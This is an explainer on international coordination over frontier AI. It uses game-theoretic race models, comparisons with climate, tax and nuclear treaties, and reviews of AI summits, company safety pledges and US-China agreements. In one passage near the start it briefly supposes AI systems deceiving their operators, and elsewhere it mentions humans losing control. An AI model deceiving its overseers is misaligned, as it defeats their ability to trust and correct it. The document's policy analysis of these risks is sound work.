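| Restraint in building dangerous systems | Yes | The least careful developer |
| Security against misuse | Yes | The least secure developer with a dangerous model |
| Shares in AI's profits | No, a larger share for one leaves less for others | None, because this is not a public good |

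If a laboratory found a reliable way to tell whether an AI system is deceiving its operators, other developers could use the method at little extra cost, so one discovery could be enough for all of them. A large country might pay for this research even if nobody else did, because it needs the results for its own systems.

Sharing the results is harder, because much safety research also makes AI more capable. For example, a better understanding of a model's inner workings could help developers both supervise and improve it. A government might therefore keep such research from a rival. Blomquist and colleagues list some work that is easier to share, including safety tests, tools that detect harmful content and procedures for responding to incidents.

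Protecting AI models from theft is a weakest-link problem. If ten developers each have a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, and nine guard theirs well, thieves can go after the tenth. Unless the tenth belongs to a rival power, the other nine have good reason to help it improve its security, much as rich countries pay for vaccination in poor ones.

Dividing AI's profits is more like the tax negotiations, where one treasury's gain is often another's loss. Access to AI models is different because a company can withhold it, and one customer's use barely reduces what is left for others. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (De Neufville, 2021) notes that interests are usually easiest to align for goods like this. Access could therefore serve as a reward for joining a club.

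Restraint is the hardest of the four, because a developer that keeps going while others stop might gain wealth or military power before anything goes wrong.

### Three games that rivals might be playing

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model this temptation for the research organisation RAND. Two countries are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. Each chooses to develop it carefully or to race, and one is certain to get there first. If both make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. If only one races, its chance is higher. Racing by either country does equal harm to both, which represents the risk of a catastrophe.

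Suppose a country that races alone has a 75 per cent chance of finishing first. Finishing first is worth 10 and finishing second is worth 2. If the danger lowers the value for each country by 1, racing alone is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − 1 = 7. The table compares this case with two others.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Winner takes most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of finishing first | 10 | 10 | 16 |
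| Value of finishing second | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| Cost of the danger to each country | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| **Payoff if both are careful** | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| **Payoff from racing alone** | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| **Payoff from being careful alone** | 3 | 0 | −3 |
| **Payoff if both race** | 5 | 2 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 5 instead of 6.

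The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each can catch a hare alone. Here the danger is greater. If one country is careful, the other gets 6 by being careful too and only 4 by racing, so an agreement to be careful would be self-enforcing. But if one races, the other gets 2 by racing and 0 by being careful. Two countries that would both prefer restraint could still race because they do not trust each other.

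When the winner takes most, the danger is as great as in the stag hunt, but racing pays again whatever the other country does. This is another prisoner's dilemma, and a more harmful one, because both countries end up with 2 instead of 6. (Abraham and colleagues assume that the loser still gains something, but the calculation works the same way if it does not.)

Restraint can hold if the harm from the danger is greater than what a country gains by improving its chance of winning. A country that races alone raises that chance by 25 percentage points. The gap between winning and losing is 8 in the first two games, so the harm has to be greater than 2. When the winner takes most, the gap is 20 and the harm has to be greater than 5.

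### How do beliefs about the danger change the game?

States can act only on what they believe about the danger. Suppose a catastrophe would mean a loss of 20 for each country, and the prizes are 10 and 2. A government that thinks racing has a 5 per cent chance of causing the catastrophe expects a loss of 1 from it and faces a prisoner's dilemma. If it puts the chance at 20 per cent, it expects a loss of 4 and faces a stag hunt. The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt at 10 per cent.

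Both governments have to be worried about the risk for either to be careful. If one puts the risk at 5 per cent and the other at 20 per cent, the first will race whatever the other does. The second then gets a payoff of 2 from racing and 0 from being careful, so it races too.

Even if both believe the figure is 20 per cent, each will be careful only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If both believed it was 50 per cent, each would need to be only 20 per cent confident that the other would be careful, so greater fear can partly make up for a lack of trust.

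A blog post from August 2026, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives a simpler rule, under which the race becomes a stag hunt once the probability of doom exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is the benefit of winning and *D* is the harm from doom. The threshold is 50 per cent if the harm equals the benefit, and 10 per cent if the harm is nine times as large.

In the RAND model, it matters how bad it would be to lose, because somebody always builds the system and a careful country may still come second. It makes no difference in the blog post, where mutual restraint means nobody builds the system, so a careful country has no winner to fear. An agreement to stop might therefore be easier to sustain than an agreement to slow down, provided each side could confirm the other had stopped.

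Some AI company leaders talk as if they were in a stag hunt. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well. In September, Amodei called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

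These statements are weaker evidence of a stag hunt than they seem, because players in a prisoner's dilemma would also rather all stop than all race. The only difference is that in a stag hunt, a company would stay careful if its rivals did, even if it had the chance to race ahead.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic about the effect of fear. If a rival is going to race anyway, a country faces the shared danger whatever it does, so the danger does not affect its decision. The same is true in the table of games, where racing against a racing rival is better by 2 in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, although the danger is four times greater in the stag hunt. Tan concludes that even a serious accident would not slow a winner-takes-all race, and suggests making developers liable for harm or sharing the prize. His model explains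 why one country would not stop alone, but because it assumes the rival will race, it does not show that two frightened countries would refuse to stop together.

### What makes a race more dangerous?

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built an early and influential model of how competition affects safety. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. The winning team's safety level is the probability that it avoids a disaster, so a team that wins with a level of 0.7 has a 30 per cent chance of causing one.

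Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. "Enmity" measures how much a team minds a rival's success. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 the team does not care who wins.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level equal to the maximum capability divided by the product of the number of teams and their enmity, capped at 1. The table applies this formula and those for better-informed teams to a maximum capability of 2.

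| Chance of disaster | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams know nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Every team knows everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% |

More teams and more enmity between them usually make a disaster more likely. The danger falls when skill matters more than cutting corners. But if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because the winner is more likely to be skilled enough to win safely.

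Information about a rival's progress can be harmful, because a leading team that knows its rival is close behind has to cut corners to stay ahead. This result seems to contradict the experience of arms control, where knowing more about the other side's weapons usually made agreements easier to keep.

The contradiction arises largely because teams in this model choose their safety level once and cannot respond to one another. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that keep advancing until each decides to stop for good. Every advance risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, both stop once the danger is high enough. If detection is slow, they may race until a disaster occurs. They also race if each thinks its rival is too likely to be a firm that never stops. When trust is moderate, faster detection may not help,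 because it can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can pause and restart development while safety research advances at a steady rate. Racing is the only stable outcome when the danger of getting ahead of safety research is low, while pacing, in which the leader waits for safety research to catch up, is the only stable outcome when the danger is high. At intermediate levels of danger, either can happen. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Pacing is harder to sustain when firms keep their models secret, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival responds.

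Together, these models suggest that it can be dangerous for rivals to know how close the race is, but helpful for them to know whether the other side is still racing. Inspections would probably reveal some information of both kinds.

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) consider rivals of unequal strength. They assume that racing to superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Two countries are most tempted to race when they are almost level. If one is well ahead, it may prefer to pause while the other races to catch up. Pausing becomes more attractive to both if they doubt that anyone can build superintelligence soon.

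Nobody has tested any of these models on a real race to build dangerous AI, and their results depend on payoffs the researchers chose. The models are more useful for identifying which facts matter than for predicting what governments will do.

### What if nobody knows where the danger begins?

Barrett and Dannenberg used laboratory experiments to study how groups respond to a dangerous threshold. In experiments of this kind, each player has some money and can spend part of it on cutting imaginary emissions. If the group cuts too little, everyone suffers a large loss.

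According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups can coordinate well enough to avoid catastrophe when they know where the threshold lies. When they are unsure, cooperation collapses and catastrophe is almost certain, though they still cooperate more than groups that face no threshold. Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be did not cause the same collapse.

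Cooperation is harder when states don't know how many cuts are needed to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would cost each of ten states 20, and each cut costs the state that makes it 1. If 50 cuts are known to be enough and nine states have made five each, the tenth can avoid a loss of 20 by making the last five cuts, which cost it 5. But if the number needed is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100, each cut reduces the risk by 1 percentage point. This is worth 2 to the ten states together but only 0.2 to the state that makes it, which is less than the cost of 1, so no state makes any cuts.

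Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be before people lost control of it, so the experiments suggest that coordination on AI would be difficult. Higher stakes could change that. If each state stood to lose 200 in the catastrophe instead of 20, a cut would be worth 2 to the state making it, and the state would act despite the uncertainty. A government that feared human extinction might reason this way.

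AI is also harder than the game because a single developer could cross the danger point however careful the others were. In the game, contributions added up, so a generous player could make up for one who gave little. The players also accepted that the catastrophe was real, whereas governments may not believe the danger from AI is real.

Negotiators could respond by agreeing on a limit that both sides can measure, such as the amount of compute used to train a model, which would give them something definite to coordinate on. But governments would know that crossing it might be harmless, so the limit would probably deter them less than the known threshold deterred the players.

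### How does AI differ from climate, tax and defence?

| | Climate | Corporate tax | NATO spending | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to act | Nearly every country | Countries where large multinationals operate | The 31 allies with armed forces | A few developers, mostly in two countries |
| What a state gains by holding out | Cheaper energy | Revenue and investment | Money for other uses | Profits and perhaps military power |
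| How others can check | Emissions data | Company accounts | Published budgets | Chips and data centres are visible, software is not |
| How quickly the problem changes | Over decades | Over years | Over years | Over months |

A handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, build the most capable models. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips they rely on, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Climate negotiators have no comparable bottleneck. But once someone has trained a model, others can copy it cheaply, which means far more people could misuse a dangerous model than could build one.

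**Large private gains.** Abraham and colleagues cite a very uncertain 2023 estimate that AI could be worth $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year worldwide. Even a small part of that would be a strong reason to keep developing AI. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

**Speed.** The same employees wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might make progress much faster. Faster progress weakens the threat of future punishment. In a second version of the RAND model, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. Suppose they face the prisoner's dilemma above, and each will race permanently if it catches the other racing. A country that cheats gets 7 instead of 6 if AGI arrives before the other country notices,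 and 5 if it arrives later. Cheating is therefore worthwhile if AGI is more likely than not to arrive before detection. A one-year delay in detecting cheating might be tolerable in a climate treaty but cause an AI agreement to fail.

Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent is the threshold at which a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. On that assumption, researchers are split over which game countries are playing, whereas climate scientists largely agree that emissions cause dangerous warming.

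Compliance with an AI agreement would be difficult to verify. The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) points out that a nuclear test shakes the ground, whereas AI development happens inside data centres and can end with a file that fits on a few disks. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what its chips are computing.

The best Chinese AI models are months, not years, behind the best American ones. In Roussel and colleagues' theoretical model, a gap this small is unfortunate because each side can believe that a sprint would decide the race. The small gap does have one advantage for negotiators, because neither side would be asking the other to accept permanent inferiority. The Soviet Union suspected that the Baruch Plan would lock it into such a position.

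### Is AI easier or harder to coordinate than climate?

Optimists can point out that an agreement on AI needs fewer participants. Even if stable agreements are usually small, one between the United States and China could cover most frontier AI.

They can also argue that the builder of a dangerous system would be among its victims. A country that burns coal suffers only a small part of the damage it causes, whereas one that lost control of a superintelligent system would share fully in the disaster. Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the usual reason for racing, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and argue that this is also why a race could provoke a war between great powers, as well as a loss of control. They therefore describe the situation as a "trust dilemma", which has the structure of a stag hunt. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that people who favour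 racing may overestimate what the winner would gain, and that one country's racing makes its rivals more likely to race.

Pessimists reply that a lead in AI brings power, so concern about relative gains is much stronger than in climate talks, especially with only two main players. *Why AGI is not like climate change* also argues that other collective-action problems tend to get easier with time. Overfishing, for example, eventually destroys the fishery, and with it the reward for cheating, whereas a lead in AI may keep growing. The blog post concedes, however, that the winner benefits only if it can control what it builds, which racing makes less likely.

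In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) scores several problems on an index of how hard they are to coordinate, and puts transformative AI orders of magnitude above climate change and nuclear weapons. This ranking depends heavily on how he scores each problem. Dasdan also cites the rapid growth of drone warfare between Russia and Ukraine as evidence that competition overwhelms restraint, but the behaviour of countries already at war is weak evidence of how rivals at peace would act. His claim that AI has low barriers to entry fits small models better than frontier ones.

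The pessimists probably describe governments' current beliefs better. But a frightening accident or a convincing demonstration of danger could change those beliefs quickly, and only a few leaders would have to change their minds. Climate policy cannot shift in the same way because so many governments have to act.

### Does the comparison mislead?

A third group thinks comparing AI with earlier problems does more harm than good. Hatz, who reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, sets out the critics' main objections. Nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Private companies play a much larger part in developing AI, and its future is harder to predict. A treaty can ban CFCs or limit the number of warheads, but a general limit on "AI" would cover medical software as well as tools for cyberattacks.

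Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ. For example, if a policy worked for nuclear weapons because tests were easy to detect, that is a good reason not to copy it for software. She also notes that past proposals, even failed ones such as the Baruch Plan, can make ambitious ideas for AI easier to discuss.

Blomquist and colleagues warn that calling AI safety a global public good may spread responsibility across all countries, even though a few companies and governments control the most dangerous systems. Poorer countries may also suspect that safety rules will hold back their development, as many did when rich countries asked them to limit emissions.

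As critics argue, no single precedent fits AI as a whole, but parts of the problem have closer matches. Allies that jointly fund safety research would have to divide the cost, as NATO members do. Governments that want to tax AI companies' profits face much the same tax competition as they did before the global minimum tax. A limit on building superintelligence would most resemble the naval and nuclear treaties, except that it would restrict a technology on which the parties' economies increasingly depend.

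## Which of these treaties do existing AI agreements resemble?

Existing AI agreements mostly resemble a weaker Paris Agreement, or the general conventions that governments signed before they agreed to cut pollution. Companies have made the most specific promises, but several of the largest have since weakened theirs. The United States and China have agreed to warn each other of serious AI incidents, but their agreement doesn't limit what either can build. No international agreement on AI penalises a country or company for staying out.

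### What have governments signed at AI summits?

Governments have ended four large AI summits since 2023 with joint statements, none of them legally binding.

| Summit | Signatories | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No |
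| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations | No | No | Yes |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At the Bletchley Park summit, governments recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to study the risks together. They also commissioned a scientific report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), which traces Britain's approach to AI regulation, describes the summit as the start of gradual consensus-building.

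In Seoul, ministers went a little further and agreed to work together to identify the capabilities at which an AI model could pose severe risks, according to the law firm Freshfields. They meant to have proposals ready for the Paris summit nine months later, but governments did not agree on any such thresholds there.

The French hosts paid less attention to catastrophic risks and more to jobs, energy use and access to AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement, for nearly opposite reasons. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The British government thought the statement was too vague about global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

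Neither country suffered for refusing. Both signed in New Delhi a year later, although Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told that summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could sign and still hold this position because the declaration required almost nothing of its signatories. The nearest precedent is the 1992 climate convention, but even that required its members to report their emissions.

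### Did AI companies keep their Seoul promises?

Sixteen companies signed safety commitments at the Seoul summit, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a framework explaining how it would test for severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable and what it would do if a model reached that level. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes their most demanding promise, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, as each government sets its own target under the Paris Agreement.

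The commitments, reproduced in the forum post *new voluntary commitments ai seoul summit*, gave companies until the Paris summit to publish their frameworks. Companies could change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

Whether the companies complied depends on what one counts.

| What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|
| Publishing a framework (all signatories) | 12 of 20 |
| Publishing a framework (the original signatories) | 10 of 16 |
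| Meeting every part of the commitment, February 2025 | Fewer than half of 16 |
| Matching risk management in other dangerous industries | Median score of 18%, highest 34% |

The first two results come from a list in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which METR, an AI evaluation group, compiled in early 2025. IBM and Samsung had published documents on related subjects, while six other companies, including France's Mistral, had published nothing that qualified. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* still listed eight frameworks as missing in November 2025.

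The third is from the Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies. According to Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), the group found that most of the original signatories had failed to meet every component of their promise. The group named Meta and xAI among them, although METR counts both as having published a framework (xAI's was a draft).

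Twelve out of twenty understates participation in the United States, where nearly all the leading developers published something. Participation was much worse in China. Zhipu was the only Chinese frontier company to sign at the summit (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and none of the three Chinese companies that eventually signed had published a framework. However, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a similar set of commitments of their own in December 2024.

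*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the promises in the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most could have promised far more by copying commitments that others had already made.

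These scores measure what companies wrote, and a company may be more or less careful in practice. The benchmark is also demanding for such a young industry. But the frameworks' more basic problem was that many of their promises were too vague to break. For example, companies often wrote that they "may consider" pausing development, and every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept.

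Several frameworks also measured risk relative to competitors' actions. If two developers each promise to keep a safeguard unless the other releases a similar model without it, both can drop the safeguard once one does. A company has some reason to want this exception, since its restraint achieves less if a rival goes ahead anyway. States often insist on something similar in arms treaties, but they usually have to give notice before they leave, whereas a company can rewrite its framework overnight. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly justifying the change, which is hard to reconcile with what they agreed to in Seoul.

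This weakening has continued. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, published new grades for leading developers. Its reviewers said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, two of which had signed the Seoul commitments.

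Companies also kept their earlier voluntary promises unevenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites evidence that they did best on labelling AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks, and worst on securing their models against theft. Security was probably the more important promise, because a stolen model could endanger everyone.

### The G7, the Council of Europe and the United Nations

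In 2023 the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, which recommends eleven actions such as testing models before release and reporting incidents. The OECD opened a reporting framework for the code in February 2025 and published the first 20 reports that April. Each organisation answers the same questions about how it manages risk, which makes the reports easier to compare. But the OECD doesn't grade the answers or check them against what companies do, so the framework has no equivalent of the Paris Agreement's expert review.

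The only binding treaty among these agreements is the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day. Countries outside Europe can also join. It takes effect after five signatories, including at least three member states, have ratified it.

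Countries that ratify the convention must ensure that their public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, they can apply the same obligations or take other measures. The convention does not cover national defence, and governments can exempt activities that protect national security, so it has little bearing on a race between rival powers.

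Each member must report within two years of joining and periodically after that. If one country thinks another has broken the convention, the two are supposed to settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means, but there is no penalty if that fails. The convention therefore resembles the human rights treaties in Poirier and Hoffman's review, which had no enforcement and little measurable effect.

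The United Nations has focused on sharing information. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue at which governments discuss AI. The panel's 40 experts write an annual report but may not tell governments what to do. The Dialogue's first two meetings were scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

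The panel is modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. A shared account of the evidence could help if rivals keep racing because they disagree about the danger. But an annual report may be out of date soon after it appears, and governments that accept the science can still refuse to act on it, as some have in the climate talks.

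### What have the United States and China agreed?

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The two governments have met more often under President Trump. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel to alert each other to incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs but quoted analysts who thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating.

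The US and Chinese governments each published their own version of the agreement. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council still calls it AI (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The wording is otherwise almost identical.

Before the two presidents met again in Shenzhen that November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Afterwards he announced that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as referring both to "any military decisions" and to "major military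 actions". The narrower wording would leave each side free to automate many smaller actions.

Neither version limits how capable an AI system can be or lets one country inspect the other, so the comparison with nuclear arms limits is misleading. Both versions are closer to the 1963 agreement that set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow, or the 1971 agreement that required them to notify each other of nuclear accidents. The superpowers signed these agreements because a misunderstanding could have destroyed both countries, and neither had to give up a weapon.

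An incident channel takes few resources, and both sides want it to work, but it can still fail when governments are angry with each other. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Reporting an AI incident could also reveal how advanced a country's systems are, so each side has a reason not to report the most revealing incidents.

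Concern about relative gains persists. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad. Trump warned at the summit that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi's position requires little sacrifice from China as long as the United States refuses to negotiate limits.

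### Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact"

The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has proposed the most ambitious agreement now under discussion. He said on 30 November 2026 that AI could soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and that countries should agree that humans must always keep control. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, in 2027, and wants it to adopt a "Manchester Compact" with four parts. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes them as follows:

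- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene
- developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks
- the public can be confident that AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The third part would go beyond the G7 framework, which relies on companies' own answers. The first part would be hard for anyone to guarantee now. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

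The institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December. Britain has offered other countries its expertise, but the announcement includes no penalty for breaking the compact or refusing to join. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block or weaken a demanding text. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham intends to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law at home. This could avoid putting British companies at a disadvantage, but Britain will be asking other countries to accept rules it has not yet adopted.

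### Are these agreements really pledge and review?

People often describe AI governance as pledge and review, but the description fits only the Seoul commitments well.

| Agreement | Binding in international law? | Who checks? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations | No | Nobody | 1992 climate convention |
| Seoul commitments | No | Outside researchers | Paris targets |
| G7 reporting framework | No | Nobody, though the OECD publishes the reports | Paris reports, without targets |
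| Council of Europe convention | Yes, once in force, for countries that ratify | Other members | 1985 ozone convention |
| UN panel and Dialogue | No | There is no promise to check | Climate science panel |
| US–China dialogue | No | Each side watches the other | Nuclear hotline |

Even the Seoul commitments lack an official reviewer. Campaigners and researchers review them instead, relying largely on what companies choose to publish. By contrast, governments have to report on their Paris targets, and NATO publishes figures on its members' spending.

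None of the six agreements penalises outsiders, but some domestic laws now apply to companies whether or not they have signed any agreement. The EU requires developers that sell the most powerful models there to manage severe risks, and can fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers can show compliance by following a code of practice that requires a safety framework. California requires large developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what counts as a violation.

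These laws have turned part of a voluntary promise into an obligation, much as national laws made the model rules for the minimum tax binding. But the tax rules let one country collect tax that another leaves uncollected. The EU can't make up for weak safety rules elsewhere if a developer stays out of its market, and its AI law does not apply to military systems.

### Is this a slow start or a failure?

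Optimists see the existing AI agreements as an ordinary beginning. Governments usually agree on principles, research and reporting before they accept limits, as they did with ozone. In just three years, governments have set up institutes that test frontier models, Europe and California have put safety frameworks into law, and the two main rivals have begun regular talks.

Critics answer that the early promises are getting weaker as AI becomes more capable. Axios reported that the companies' voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. By contrast, members of the ozone treaty tightened its schedule as the evidence of danger grew.

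So far, AI diplomacy looks more like the early climate talks than the ozone talks. Binding limits came two years after the first ozone convention, five years after the first climate convention and nine years after the nuclear hotline. Three years is therefore not long for diplomacy, but frontier AI is changing much faster than the problems those negotiators faced. The companies' retreat from their promises is also more worrying than the emptiness of the summit declarations, because keeping those promises could have required them to give something up.

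### Will it take a disaster?

Some people expect governments to accept binding AI rules only after a crisis, just as they accepted binding rules on nuclear accidents after the one at Chernobyl in April 1986. The Soviet government announced the accident two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. Five months after the accident, governments adopted one treaty requiring early warning of such accidents and another on emergency help. They moved this quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had already published guidelines on both subjects.

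Rules on the safety of the reactors themselves took much longer. Chernobyl eventually led to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which governments adopted in 1994. Under it, countries report on their own power stations and review one another's reports, but face no penalties.

The financial crisis of 2008 had a larger effect on the rules. Before it, a bank with €100 billion of risk-adjusted assets could operate with as little as €2 billion of common equity, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. Under the Basel III standards, which regulators agreed in 2010, the same bank needs €7 billion, including a buffer. These standards are not a treaty either. Countries put them into their own laws, and several have repeatedly delayed the final part, which regulators agreed in 2017.

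Covid-19 suggests that even a major disaster may not produce a prompt or complete agreement. People who argue that crises produce agreements tend to cite Chernobyl and overlook cases like this. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic had caused about 15 million deaths by the end of 2021. Its members adopted a pandemic agreement only in May 2025, without the United States, and left the hardest question, how to share virus samples and the vaccines made from them, for later talks.

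A crisis probably helps most when its cause is obvious, a few governments or regulators can act, and someone has already worked out what the rules should be. With AI, a few governments or regulators might be able to act, and work on testing standards might help prepare the rules. It is less certain that the cause would be obvious. Days before Burnham announced his proposal, hackers attacked Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. He said the speed and nature of the attack suggested they had used AI tools, but investigators had not yet established the cause.

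## Could the mechanisms that worked elsewhere work for AI?

Some of these mechanisms could work in part for AI. A club that controls access to chips and markets could bring many countries under common safety rules, and inspectors could probably enforce a limit on the largest training runs for a few years. Neither would prevent much of the danger unless both the United States and China took part, and other countries have few ways to put pressure on the United States. Taxes and spending pledges would be easier to agree on but would do less to stop anyone building a dangerous system.

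### A club that certifies countries

Members of the ozone treaty refused to trade CFCs with countries outside it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed similar trade restrictions for AI. An International AI Organization would check whether each country regulates its developers to an agreed standard, and certify those that do. Members would refuse to import products that rely on AI developed in uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

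The organization would inspect governments, and each government would inspect its own companies. Aviation works in much the same way. A UN agency audits how well each country oversees its airlines, but it can't punish a country that fails. The US regulator can punish that country by barring its airlines from the United States.

Under one version of the plan, a country would have to license any model trained with more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) calculations and any data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent chips to unlicensed developers. Poorer countries could ask the organization to inspect companies for them.

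Trade bans have their own free-riding problem, because each member would like the others to bear the cost of cutting off trade. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country should have to enforce the ban to keep its certificate. Suppose enforcement costs a member 1 unit a year and losing the certificate would cost it 4. The member would then enforce the ban. But the certificate loses value if large markets leave. If the club lost more than three quarters of its trade, losing the certificate would cost less than 1 unit, and the remaining members would have no reason to enforce the ban. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the exit of a few key markets could set off a cascade in which others stop enforcing too.

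The import ban would be hard to enforce. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified AI model to design a car. Negotiators of the ozone treaty gave up on banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them for a similar reason. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical products, and expect export controls to adapt.

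Chips are a better target because they are physical and few companies can make them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with an international agency to monitor national rules. Withholding chips has less effect on a country that already has a large stock or can make its own.

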